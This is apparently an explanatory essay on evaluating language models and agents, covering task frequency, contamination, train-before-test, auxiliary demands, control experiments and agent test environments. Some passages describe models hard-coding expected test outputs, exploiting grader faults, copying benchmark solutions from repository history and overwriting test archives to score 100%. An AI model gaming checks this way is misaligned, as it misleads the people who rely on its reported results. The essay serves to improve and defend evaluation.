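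Some of the difficulty now showed up in the length of o1's reasoning instead of in its accuracy. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length in tokens. For the cipher and the acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, although its accuracy was nearly the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost identical. Someone who pays by the token would want to know about the extra tokens, which accuracy doesn't measure.

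The effect of *output* probability didn't shrink much, if at all. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was so inaccurate on improbable sentences that its score had little room to fall, but it provides no evidence that training for reasoning removed the effect.

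The o1 preview is two years old, so its scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for 2026 models, but recent work on other tasks does support the idea that frequency matters. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted an artificial task into the training data and compared training runs that differed only in how often it appeared, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation with C4. The models learned frequent tasks first, and larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller ones did. The models also learned a task less well when its examples came in clumps at long intervals than when the same overall proportion of examples was spread evenly.

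*FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies how common the words are in tests of grammar. When researchers asked six base models yes-or-no questions about certain sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", average accuracy fell from 90.5% with common words to 72.6% with the rarest. For sentences like "There is bound to be a delay", it fell from 88.5% to 76.1%. But when researchers instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and incorrect sentences, accuracy on this second type was 86.0% with common words and 88.6% with the rarest, averaged over seven models. Rare words may make it harder for a model to answer a question about grammar without affecting how well it distinguishes correct sentences from incorrect ones.

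### Choosing rare tasks

Making a task rarer can easily make it harder too. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) created rare versions of arithmetic problems by adding digits, turning whole numbers into decimals or using base 2. For counting tasks, it used less common objects and longer lists. People also make more mistakes with longer numbers and lists, so a lower score on these versions may not be due to their rarity. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that the shift cipher avoids this problem. The number of steps depends on the size of the shift, but a shift's frequency doesn't rise or fall steadily with its size.

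Evaluators could also draw tasks at random from a large family, as *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) does for problems with artificial languages. Otherwise they will tend to pick the tasks that come to mind first, which are probably also common in the training data.

In the folder example, the folder's name could affect the result. Programmers normally leave a folder called "vendor" alone, because it contains other people's code, and edit one called "src", which contains their own. A model trained on their work would probably leave "vendor" alone without any instruction. Suppose the agent leaves "vendor" unchanged in 98% of runs with the protection rule and 97% without it. The rule made almost no difference, so the 98% is poor evidence that the agent follows instructions. If the agent leaves "src" unchanged in 85% of runs with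 the rule and 10% without it, the 85% is much better evidence, even though it is lower.

### Equal practice before a test

Developers also decide which tasks a model practises. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training. For example, some developers added questions with answers to their pretraining data, and others tried several mixtures of text and kept the one with the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which developers rank documents by similarity to benchmark questions and, by default, keep the top 10% of the text.

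Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

They tested this on 56 base models, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

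A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the amount of computation used to pretrain it. Models below the computation threshold c only guess, with accuracy r, and above it accuracy rises with computation at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. ε is noise.

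The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to about half a percentage point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already had some training of this kind.

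The adjustment can also change the ranking of model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model did no better than chance, so larger Pythia models seemed to bring no benefit. After it, none of the three families looked better than the others at equal computation.

To check the method, the researchers deliberately gave copies of some older models an unfair advantage by fine-tuning them on the practice data. This put the copies about 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave both groups further practice, and the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

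Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether newer models did better on MMLU because they had memorized its questions. They used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally don't show the model the possible answers. The evaluator instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format, but newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorizing the questions should have helped in both formats, so the lead probably came from practice with multiple choice. The newer models' lead on MMLU also fell, from 7 points to less than 1, when the researchers stopped listing the options.

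This is a strong argument for MMLU, which is supposed to test knowledge. It is weaker for GSM8K, where the practice was solving mathematics problems. If newer models have learned more mathematics from such problems, they are better at mathematics, and the older models may have caught up because the fine-tuning taught them some too. Whether an evaluator should adjust for practice therefore depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A developer comparing pretraining methods would want to remove the effect of practice, but a school buying a mathematics tutor would not.

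Giving models equal practice on a task can also change conclusions about progress. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, which researchers call *emergence*. The older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After the models practised on 64,000 examples, this threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰. Part of the apparent threshold came from smaller models' trouble with the task rather than a lack of knowledge.

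### Potential and performance as shipped

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each on that benchmark's test questions. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

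They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*. For every pair of models, one checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Without fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. Fine-tuning raised the average τ to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and increased agreement for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

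To test whether fine-tuning itself produces the ranking of models, the researchers measured how well each model predicted new text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and a collection of scientific papers. All the text was from 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking by prediction of this text before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the benchmark rankings seem to reflect something that was already in the models. The agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51) for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

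After fine-tuning, a single component explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and it rose with pretraining computation. Some differences between benchmarks that look like separate abilities may therefore come from what each developer had its models practise. However, the study is limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. It also left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in over 20% of models, so the results may make the method look more reliable than it is.

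The main objection to train-before-test is that nobody uses the fine-tuned models it evaluates. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say they measure a model's *potential*, while an ordinary test measures its performance as released. Potential may be the better guide for the company in the folder example if it plans to fine-tune an agent on its own code, but it needs the ordinary score if it will use the agent as delivered. Some commercial providers also make fine-tuning difficult, which rules out the method for many models a company might consider.

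Train-before-test is also a poor fit for the folder evaluation, because fine-tuning each agent on examples of agents leaving protected folders alone would train the tendency the company wants to measure. The company could instead train the agents to use its tools and file formats on jobs without protected folders. Unfamiliarity with the tools would then affect the result less, but the company would still have to check that this training didn't change how well the agents follow instructions.

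Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to train models on the test questions without showing them the answers. The model is first trained by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format. It then answers each remaining question several times, and the training rewards the attempts that match its most frequent answer. On a mathematics benchmark, the final score varied by less than 1% depending on the choice of the first question. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the same benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the practice data.

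### When the model has seen the questions

*Contamination* means that the training data included the test questions or close copies of them. A memorized answer helps only when the same question comes up again, whereas practice can teach a model a skill it can use on new questions. Both raise the score, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the usual measurements during fine-tuning can't distinguish contamination from real improvement. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2025), most models have no public figures on how far their training data overlaps with test data, and outsiders can't measure the overlap without access to the training data.

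Those who do have the data can search it for benchmark questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) searched its fine-tuning data for text that matched a question apart from capitalization and punctuation, for runs of 13 tokens shared with a question, and for passages similar in meaning to one. The last search is meant to catch paraphrases and translations, which the first two can miss.

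*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar check for agents, with 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test problems. The check compares the full instructions of each training task with the problem statement or user request of each test, and leaves out reference answers and private scoring criteria. It could therefore miss a training document that contained only the solution to a test problem. For agents, contamination can also happen during the test, as when the agents in an earlier example found solutions to hacking challenges on blogs.

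None of these searches rules out that a model was trained on examples of the task. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked at Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models fine-tuned from the same base model. Vicuna's fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of RTE, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and Alpaca's contained none. Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than the base model on RTE, and Alpaca scored 3.1% higher. The two models also differed in other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole gap.

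Evaluators who lack access to the training data can compare a model's scores on the public questions with its scores on questions it is unlikely to have seen.

| New questions | What a lower score on them can reveal | Other possible explanations | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private: written like the public ones but never published | The model saw the public questions | The private questions are harder | Practice with the same format |
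| Renewed: written after the training data was collected | The model saw the older questions | Topics or difficulty have changed | Practice with the same format |
| Altered: public questions with changed names, numbers or wording | The model relied on memorized details | The new version is rarer or harder | Memorized methods that still work after the change |

Comparing several models helps separate these explanations. In an invented example, model A scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones, while model B scores 72% and 60%. The private questions are probably harder, since both models do worse on them. A's score falls by 15 points and B's by 12, which is little evidence that A saw the public questions. If B had scored 72% on both sets, A's drop would be much more suspicious.

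Private questions also stop being private once evaluators send them to a commercial model, because its developer may keep them. Evaluators should record which companies have received the questions and be more cautious about high scores from those companies' later models. New questions avoid this problem the first time they are used, but somebody has to keep writing more.

Altered questions are easy to write, but a drop in accuracy on them is hard to interpret. When McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers in the temperature-conversion formula, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 33% to 0%. This could happen even if no test question had leaked, because the original formula is common in ordinary text and the new one isn't. Results on letter-string analogies with an altered alphabet are ambiguous in the same way. An evaluator who suspects contamination should therefore change a detail without making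 the question rarer, for instance by replacing one common name with another, and check that people don't find the new version harder.

### What training against a checker predicts

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, so the method that McCoy and colleagues applied to pretraining should yield predictions here too. They say that a full analysis has to include every kind of training a model has had. Models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning should improve most on mathematics, programming and other checkable tasks, and less on work that no program can grade, such as deciding whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion.

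The o1 results fit this prediction. All the tasks in that study have answers that a short program can check, and o1 did much better than earlier models on many of them. The behavior of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues asked to write research papers also fits the prediction. Those agents completed the engineering but drew sweeping conclusions from weak data. The Kirgis study has only two graded papers and no comparison with models trained in another way, so it can't show that the training was the cause.

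*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares textbook logic with the way people reason in conversation. If someone says "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn", most people conclude that they won't get paid otherwise, but this doesn't follow in formal logic. Reasoning models did almost perfectly when everyday reasoning and textbook logic agreed, and substantially worse when they didn't. One would expect training on problems with formally correct answers to cause this gap, but textbooks in the pretraining data could also cause it. Some users would prefer the textbook answer anyway.

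Wang and Heckel's experiments suggest that part of the improvement from further training on checkable tasks comes from familiarity with the tasks. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters, with several versions that other researchers had trained further, many by reinforcement learning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the base model. After they gave all the models the same practice on the test questions, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, which may have taught it something that practice alone doesn't.

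The practice was reinforcement learning, so the base model may have improved at mathematics as well as learned what the task required. Wang and Heckel separately let models practise on half of the questions and found that they did almost as well on the other half. This makes it unlikely that the models had only adapted to particular questions, but it doesn't show whether they had become more familiar with the task or better at reasoning. The original 27-point gap also came from scores in different papers, and some of it may be due to differences in how the researchers ran the tests. The results are good evidence that a short practice period can produce much of the gain, but they don't show that the gain is useless.

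We can also predict that training a model on a checker will lead it to satisfy the checker even when this doesn't achieve the goal. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to fix a bug. Five fix it, ten hard-code the expected outputs for the test's inputs, and 85 fail. A checker that only runs the test gives all 15 passing attempts the same reward, so training makes both the real fixes and the hard-coded outputs more likely.

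An imperfect checker doesn't always have this result. Wang and Heckel's method rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 6 give the right one, training makes the wrong answer more probable. Even so, the base model's accuracy rose considerably, presumably because its most common answer was right often enough. Wang and Heckel warn that the method can fail when the model isn't competent enough to begin with. How far training leads a model away from the goal depends on how often the checker rewards the wrong thing.

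Agents that exploit faults in graders fit the second prediction, but an agent may also do this because it is good at finding the easiest way to finish a job. To show that training was the cause, developers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a checker that accepts a shortcut and one with a checker that rejects it. They would then give both copies new tasks with a different shortcut. If the first copy takes it more often, the difference must come from the checker.

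The company in the folder example can't train the models, but it can change what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the agent edits the protected folder in 3% of runs when the edit would only tidy up the code, and in 12% when it would make a failing test pass. This difference fits the prediction, but the edit that fixes the test also does more to finish the job. So the company should add runs in which the edit would help the user just as much but wouldn't change any test result. If the agent edits the folder in about 12% of these runs too, the usefulness of the edit explains the difference. If the rate stays near 3%, the agent is probably responding to the test.

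## Test conditions and control experiments

The runs in which an edit helps the user but changes no test result are a *control experiment*. They remove one possible cause of the behaviour and keep the rest of the task the same. Evaluators also need control experiments to explain failures, because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability they want to measure.

Developmental psychologists also have to work out why an infant fails a test. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers think that babies do know this but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Melanie Mitchell uses this example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture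 at the NeurIPS conference, to argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of babies and animals.

### Failing despite having the ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and *competence* as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers often point out that a model can succeed without competence, for example by repeating a memorized answer, but they rarely consider that it might fail despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence *auxiliary oversight*. They treat it as a form of *anthropocentric bias*, which means judging models by human standards without justifying their use.

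A competent model can fail because of auxiliary demands, too little computation during the test, or interference between its internal processes.

Auxiliary demands are easiest to see in tests of grammar. A researcher can simply ask a model which of two sentences is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, did this with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and told the model to answer 1 or 2. (Millière and Rathkopf credit this prompt to a later study by Hu and Frank, which used a different wording.) To answer, the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and report the result as a number. The researcher can avoid these demands by calculating how probable the model finds each sentence:

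log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Hu and Levy compared this method with prompting the model with a question, using six models, three of them versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results, and the few exceptions came from tests of word prediction and plausibility, not grammar. When prompted, models that did better than chance were more accurate if they saw both sentences in one prompt than if they judged each sentence separately.

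Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the *demand gap* as a difference in log odds, where *p* is accuracy on the easier format and *q* is accuracy on the more demanding one:

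gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

For example, a hypothetical small model that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of 0.98 in log-odds, and a large one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. The gap shrank as model size increased in tests of grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not significantly in a test of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, it showed its abilities earlier in the less demanding formats. When an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test format, as well as on how much practice the models have had.

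These results show that a wrong answer about grammar is poor evidence that a model can't distinguish the two sentences, but not that probabilities are always the better measure. A company that wants a model to proofread letters needs it to report errors when asked, so the question isn't an auxiliary demand in this case. Many commercial developers also don't give outsiders access to the probabilities. OpenAI removed this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

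### Comparing people and models under matched conditions

Auxiliary demands distort a comparison between people and models when the two don't face the same demands. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from research on nested sentences, such as "The dog that the boys near the house like barks", where "barks" has to agree with "dog" even though "boys" and "house" come between them. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences.

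Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023 with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, to match the preparation that people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the ones people had seen.

The rerun removes the evidence that people are better at this kind of agreement. It doesn't establish that the models already had the full ability before they saw the examples, because a model can learn from examples in its prompt. The people may also have learned from their practice. Lampinen's version is still the fairer comparison, because both groups had a chance to find out what the researchers wanted. The original scores are more relevant to someone who plans to use a model without examples.

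### Computation and interference

A model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can't complete some long chains of reasoning, however well it was trained. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and a record of its partial results. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which reasoning models did better on hard mathematics and science problems when researchers let them write more before answering.

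More computation can help a model even if it writes no intermediate text. One experimental model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. In one test item, someone is making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. The model had to identify what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few passes and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more passes, although its parameters and the question stayed the same.

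Evaluators should state the computation budget when they report that a model can't do something. Preferably, they should test several budgets and report the score at each, since a score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do. They should also state the budget when they report a success. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of abstract puzzles, but according to Mitchell the computation cost almost $5,000 per task. The score is good evidence of what o3 could do under generous conditions, but few customers would pay that much per task.

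In an agent evaluation, a limit can also make a failed run look successful. Suppose the company in the folder example stops every run after a fixed number of tokens, and some runs end before the late formatting request. The folder is unchanged in those runs only because the agent never received that request, so the company should exclude them from the adherence score and report how many it excluded.

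Interference is harder to detect from outside. Researchers have studied it in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A network can memorize the training examples first and later develop a general method. For a while the memorized answers interfere with that method, and the network still does badly on new examples. Its accuracy improves once training has removed the memorized answers. The researchers discovered this by examining the network's internal computations. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers could not have known that the network had already developed the general method.

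### A competent strategy that isn't human

The second bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the tendency to dismiss a model's success because the model reached the answer in a different way from a person. On their view, competence depends on how general the model's strategy is. They imagine a model that adds numbers by a general method no human uses. If the method works on new numbers, the model is competent at addition. A model that looks up each sum in an enormous table of memorized answers isn't, because it fails when a sum is missing from the table.

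One could object that human thinking is the proper standard, because people are the only clear example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for research, but they oppose building human details into the definition of an ability. A model would then be unable to have the ability by definition, whatever experiments showed.

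Evaluators rarely know how general a strategy is until they have tested it on many kinds of variation, and they can disagree about which variations are fair.

### The dispute over letter strings

Such a disagreement arose over letter-string problems. In one example, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) found that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of their analogy tasks, including these letter strings and a set of number puzzles. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve new analogies without training on them.

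Critics suspected that GPT-3 depended on the familiar order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, replaced it with an invented alphabet and used steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shuffled between two and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet in every prompt. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but three GPT models became less accurate. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of these problems, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. On the hardest problems, people solved only 26.0%, and GPT-4 19.5%.

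Lewis and Mitchell also altered the number puzzles, in which the solver fills the blank cell of a grid. In the original puzzles the blank was always at the bottom right.

| Version of the number puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets had added an auxiliary demand. A model has to count to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. They gave Hodel and West's problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It generally used a program to look up the positions, without being told to, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from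 people's. Without the programs, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. The results were almost the same with a new invented alphabet, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized the published problems.

The error tables in the reply are more informative than the overall comparison. They list 50 errors in 120 problems, so GPT-4 with programs was right 58% of the time. It got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on, and in those nine it hadn't used a program to measure the step in the example. This supports the counting explanation. It also failed all 20 problems in which it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, but 16 of those answers followed another valid rule. In a sorting problem, for instance, "swap the second and fourth letters" can fit the example as well as "put the letters in order". By Webb and colleagues' count, 46% of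 GPT-4's errors fitted an alternative rule, and so did 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to programs. The version without programs had to give only its answer and ran at a temperature of zero. The other could reason at length, ran at a temperature of one, and got another try whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning.

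Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets. When asked for the letter before or after a given one, the models were generally right. If a problem required four such look-ups and a model got each one right 95% of the time (both figures are invented), a model that reasoned perfectly and made independent errors would solve 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the problems. Look-up errors at that rate wouldn't bring a perfect reasoner down to 45%, although look-ups may be harder in the middle of a problem than on their own. The puzzles with a moved blank need no alphabet at all, and GPT-4 identified the position of the blank in all nine checks. Moving the blank may add a different auxiliary demand, because when the blank comes last, a model only has to continue the text, as pretraining taught it to do.

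The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The 2022 study supports the claim that GPT-3 could solve these kinds of analogy about as well as the people it was compared with. GPT models that had to answer directly did not reliably repeat this success when the problems were slightly altered. The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve many of the altered letter strings when it could use programs and reason before answering, so the earlier failures don't prove that it was unable to reason by analogy. None of the studies shows that GPT-4 had a general ability equal to a person's.

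A cleaner test would print each letter's position beside it in the prompt and keep the other conditions the same. If accuracy with the altered alphabets rose to match accuracy with the ordinary one, counting would be the likely obstacle. If it stayed low, something other than counting would be the cause. The models in this dispute are years old, but evaluators can use the same control on current ones.

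### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Control experiments are equally important when a model succeeds. Mitchell recommends six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
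4. Find out how the system produces its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Her example of a good control experiment is the study of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognize playing cards, answering by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of signalling to the horse, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that the abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been reading small, involuntary changes in people's expressions that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

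In many agent evaluations, the questioner knows the answer. In the folder example, a second model might play the user, with the protection rule in its instructions. It could write "tidy up the formatting, but be careful with the shared files", and the agent might leave the folder alone because of that hint. The company can run the test again with a simulated user whose instructions omit the rule. If the agent edits the folder more often, the original score partly measured its response to hints.

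A control rules out only the explanation it tests. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it back, and they nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the infants' preference changed too. The original lead author challenged this result in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI evaluation has too few exchanges of this kind.

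Her own group tested whether correct answers came from the intended rule, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "horizontal". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave the puzzles to people and to three models (o3, a Claude model and a Gemini model), and also asked for the rule in words. When the grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models' rule was either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept.

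The models received the grids as digits, each standing for a colour. In one puzzle about orientation, Gemini gave a rule based on the values of these digits, which people looking at coloured squares couldn't have used. The input format may therefore have caused some of the difference between models and people. A stated rule also doesn't prove how a model found its answer. Mitchell reports that the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced. This makes the rules more credible, but they would also match if a model worked out its explanation afterwards.

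An unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. If it works just as well on new puzzles, dismissing it would be mechanistic chauvinism. Researchers can test this by writing puzzles on which the intended rule and the model's rule give different answers. A model that relies on the digits should also change its answers when the researcher assigns different digits to the colours, whereas one that uses orientation should not.

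In the same experiments, models given images solved few puzzles, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then got the grid's dimensions wrong. Scoring only whether the grid is correct counts these cases as failures of abstract reasoning, even though the model identified the rule.

### One model, two harnesses

For an agent, many of the test conditions are part of the harness, which can add auxiliary demands or remove them.

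Suppose a benchmark consists of small computer games that people can always solve. A hypothetical model scores 60% with the standard harness that the organizers use for every model, and 95% with a harness that the model's developer designed for it.

The 60% score is the right one for comparing the model with others that used the standard harness, while the 95% score is better evidence of what the model can do with support designed for it. Comparing the 95% with another model's score on the standard harness would be a mistake, because the difference could come entirely from the harness. Evaluators also can't tell from the two scores why the developer's harness helped. It may have kept information that the model needed and would otherwise have lost, in which case the 60% underestimates the model's reasoning, or it may have done part of the work that the benchmark was supposed to test. Evaluators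 could find out by adding the developer's features to the standard harness one at a time.

### What a report should state

The right test conditions depend on the claim being tested. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should give it clear instructions, suitable tools and a large budget. To predict how a product will behave, they should copy the conditions in which people will use it. To compare models with each other or with people, they need conditions that suit both sides equally, and identical prompts may not be enough.

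Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, offer a questionnaire of 27 questions for documenting an evaluation. It covers who made the evaluation and why, what it measures, where the data came from, how the scoring works, and what evidence there is that the results are reliable and valid. For an agent, a report should also give enough detail about the conditions for others to repeat the test:

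| Condition | What to state | In the folder example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model and harness, and the full system prompt | The same model in a new harness counts as a new system |
| Preparation | Instructions, examples, practice and feedback, for models and people alike | Whether the prompt explained what the formatting program changes |
| Input | Whether the system received text, images or codes | Whether it saw a full list of files |
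| Tools | What the system could use and what it actually used | Whether it could preview changes before making them |
| Computation | Temperature, reasoning settings, and limits on tokens, steps, time and cost | How many runs ended before the late request |
| Memory | What the harness kept, shortened or deleted | Whether the rule was still in the prompt |
| Attempts | Number of runs, retries and excluded results | Whether anyone restarted a run after a crash |
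| Controls | Other explanations tested, with the results | The edit rate when the simulated user didn't know the rule |

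## Environments, tools and graders for agents

To run an agent many times under the same conditions, evaluators have to build an *environment*: the files, programs, accounts and simulated people that the agent can act on. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that an agent's input includes the interfaces of its tools and the initial state of its surroundings, as well as the text or images that a chatbot would receive. A mistake in any of these can change the score.

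### Building a task step by step

The company in the folder example first creates a starting state by copying a real project that still uses the old library into a *container*, an isolated space in which programs run as if they had a computer to themselves. It also keeps every program in the container at the same version, because updates would change the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. Some of its tasks used live websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks.

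If developers have already replaced the library in a later version of the project, the company has to delete that part of the project's history so that an agent can't copy their solution. Some models copied solutions this way on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the ranking company Artificial Analysis stopped using the benchmark as a result.

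A guide from the UK AI Security Institute includes a hacking challenge in which the agent gets a command line, a to-do list and three attempts at an answer. It passes if its answer contains a secret string hidden in the container. The company should give its agent the same tools the agent will have at work. The protected folder has to be writable. If it were read-only, the agent couldn't break the rule, and it would be reminded that the folder is special by the error message after a failed edit.

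The instructions must state every requirement that the grader checks. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. El Filali and Bedar say that such a task measures guesswork. METR asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that stopped at the target, as instructed, did worse than models that ignored it. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. The instruction "Never edit this folder" may not meet that standard, because some programs leave temporary files wherever they run, and experts could disagree about whether that counts as editing. The task's designers could instead write "do not create, change or delete any file in this folder" and set up the programs to store temporary files elsewhere.

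The agent should know the requirements but have no access to the tests that check them. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive inside the agent's environment. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. The agent could therefore replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. The company should keep its tests outside the container until the agent has stopped.

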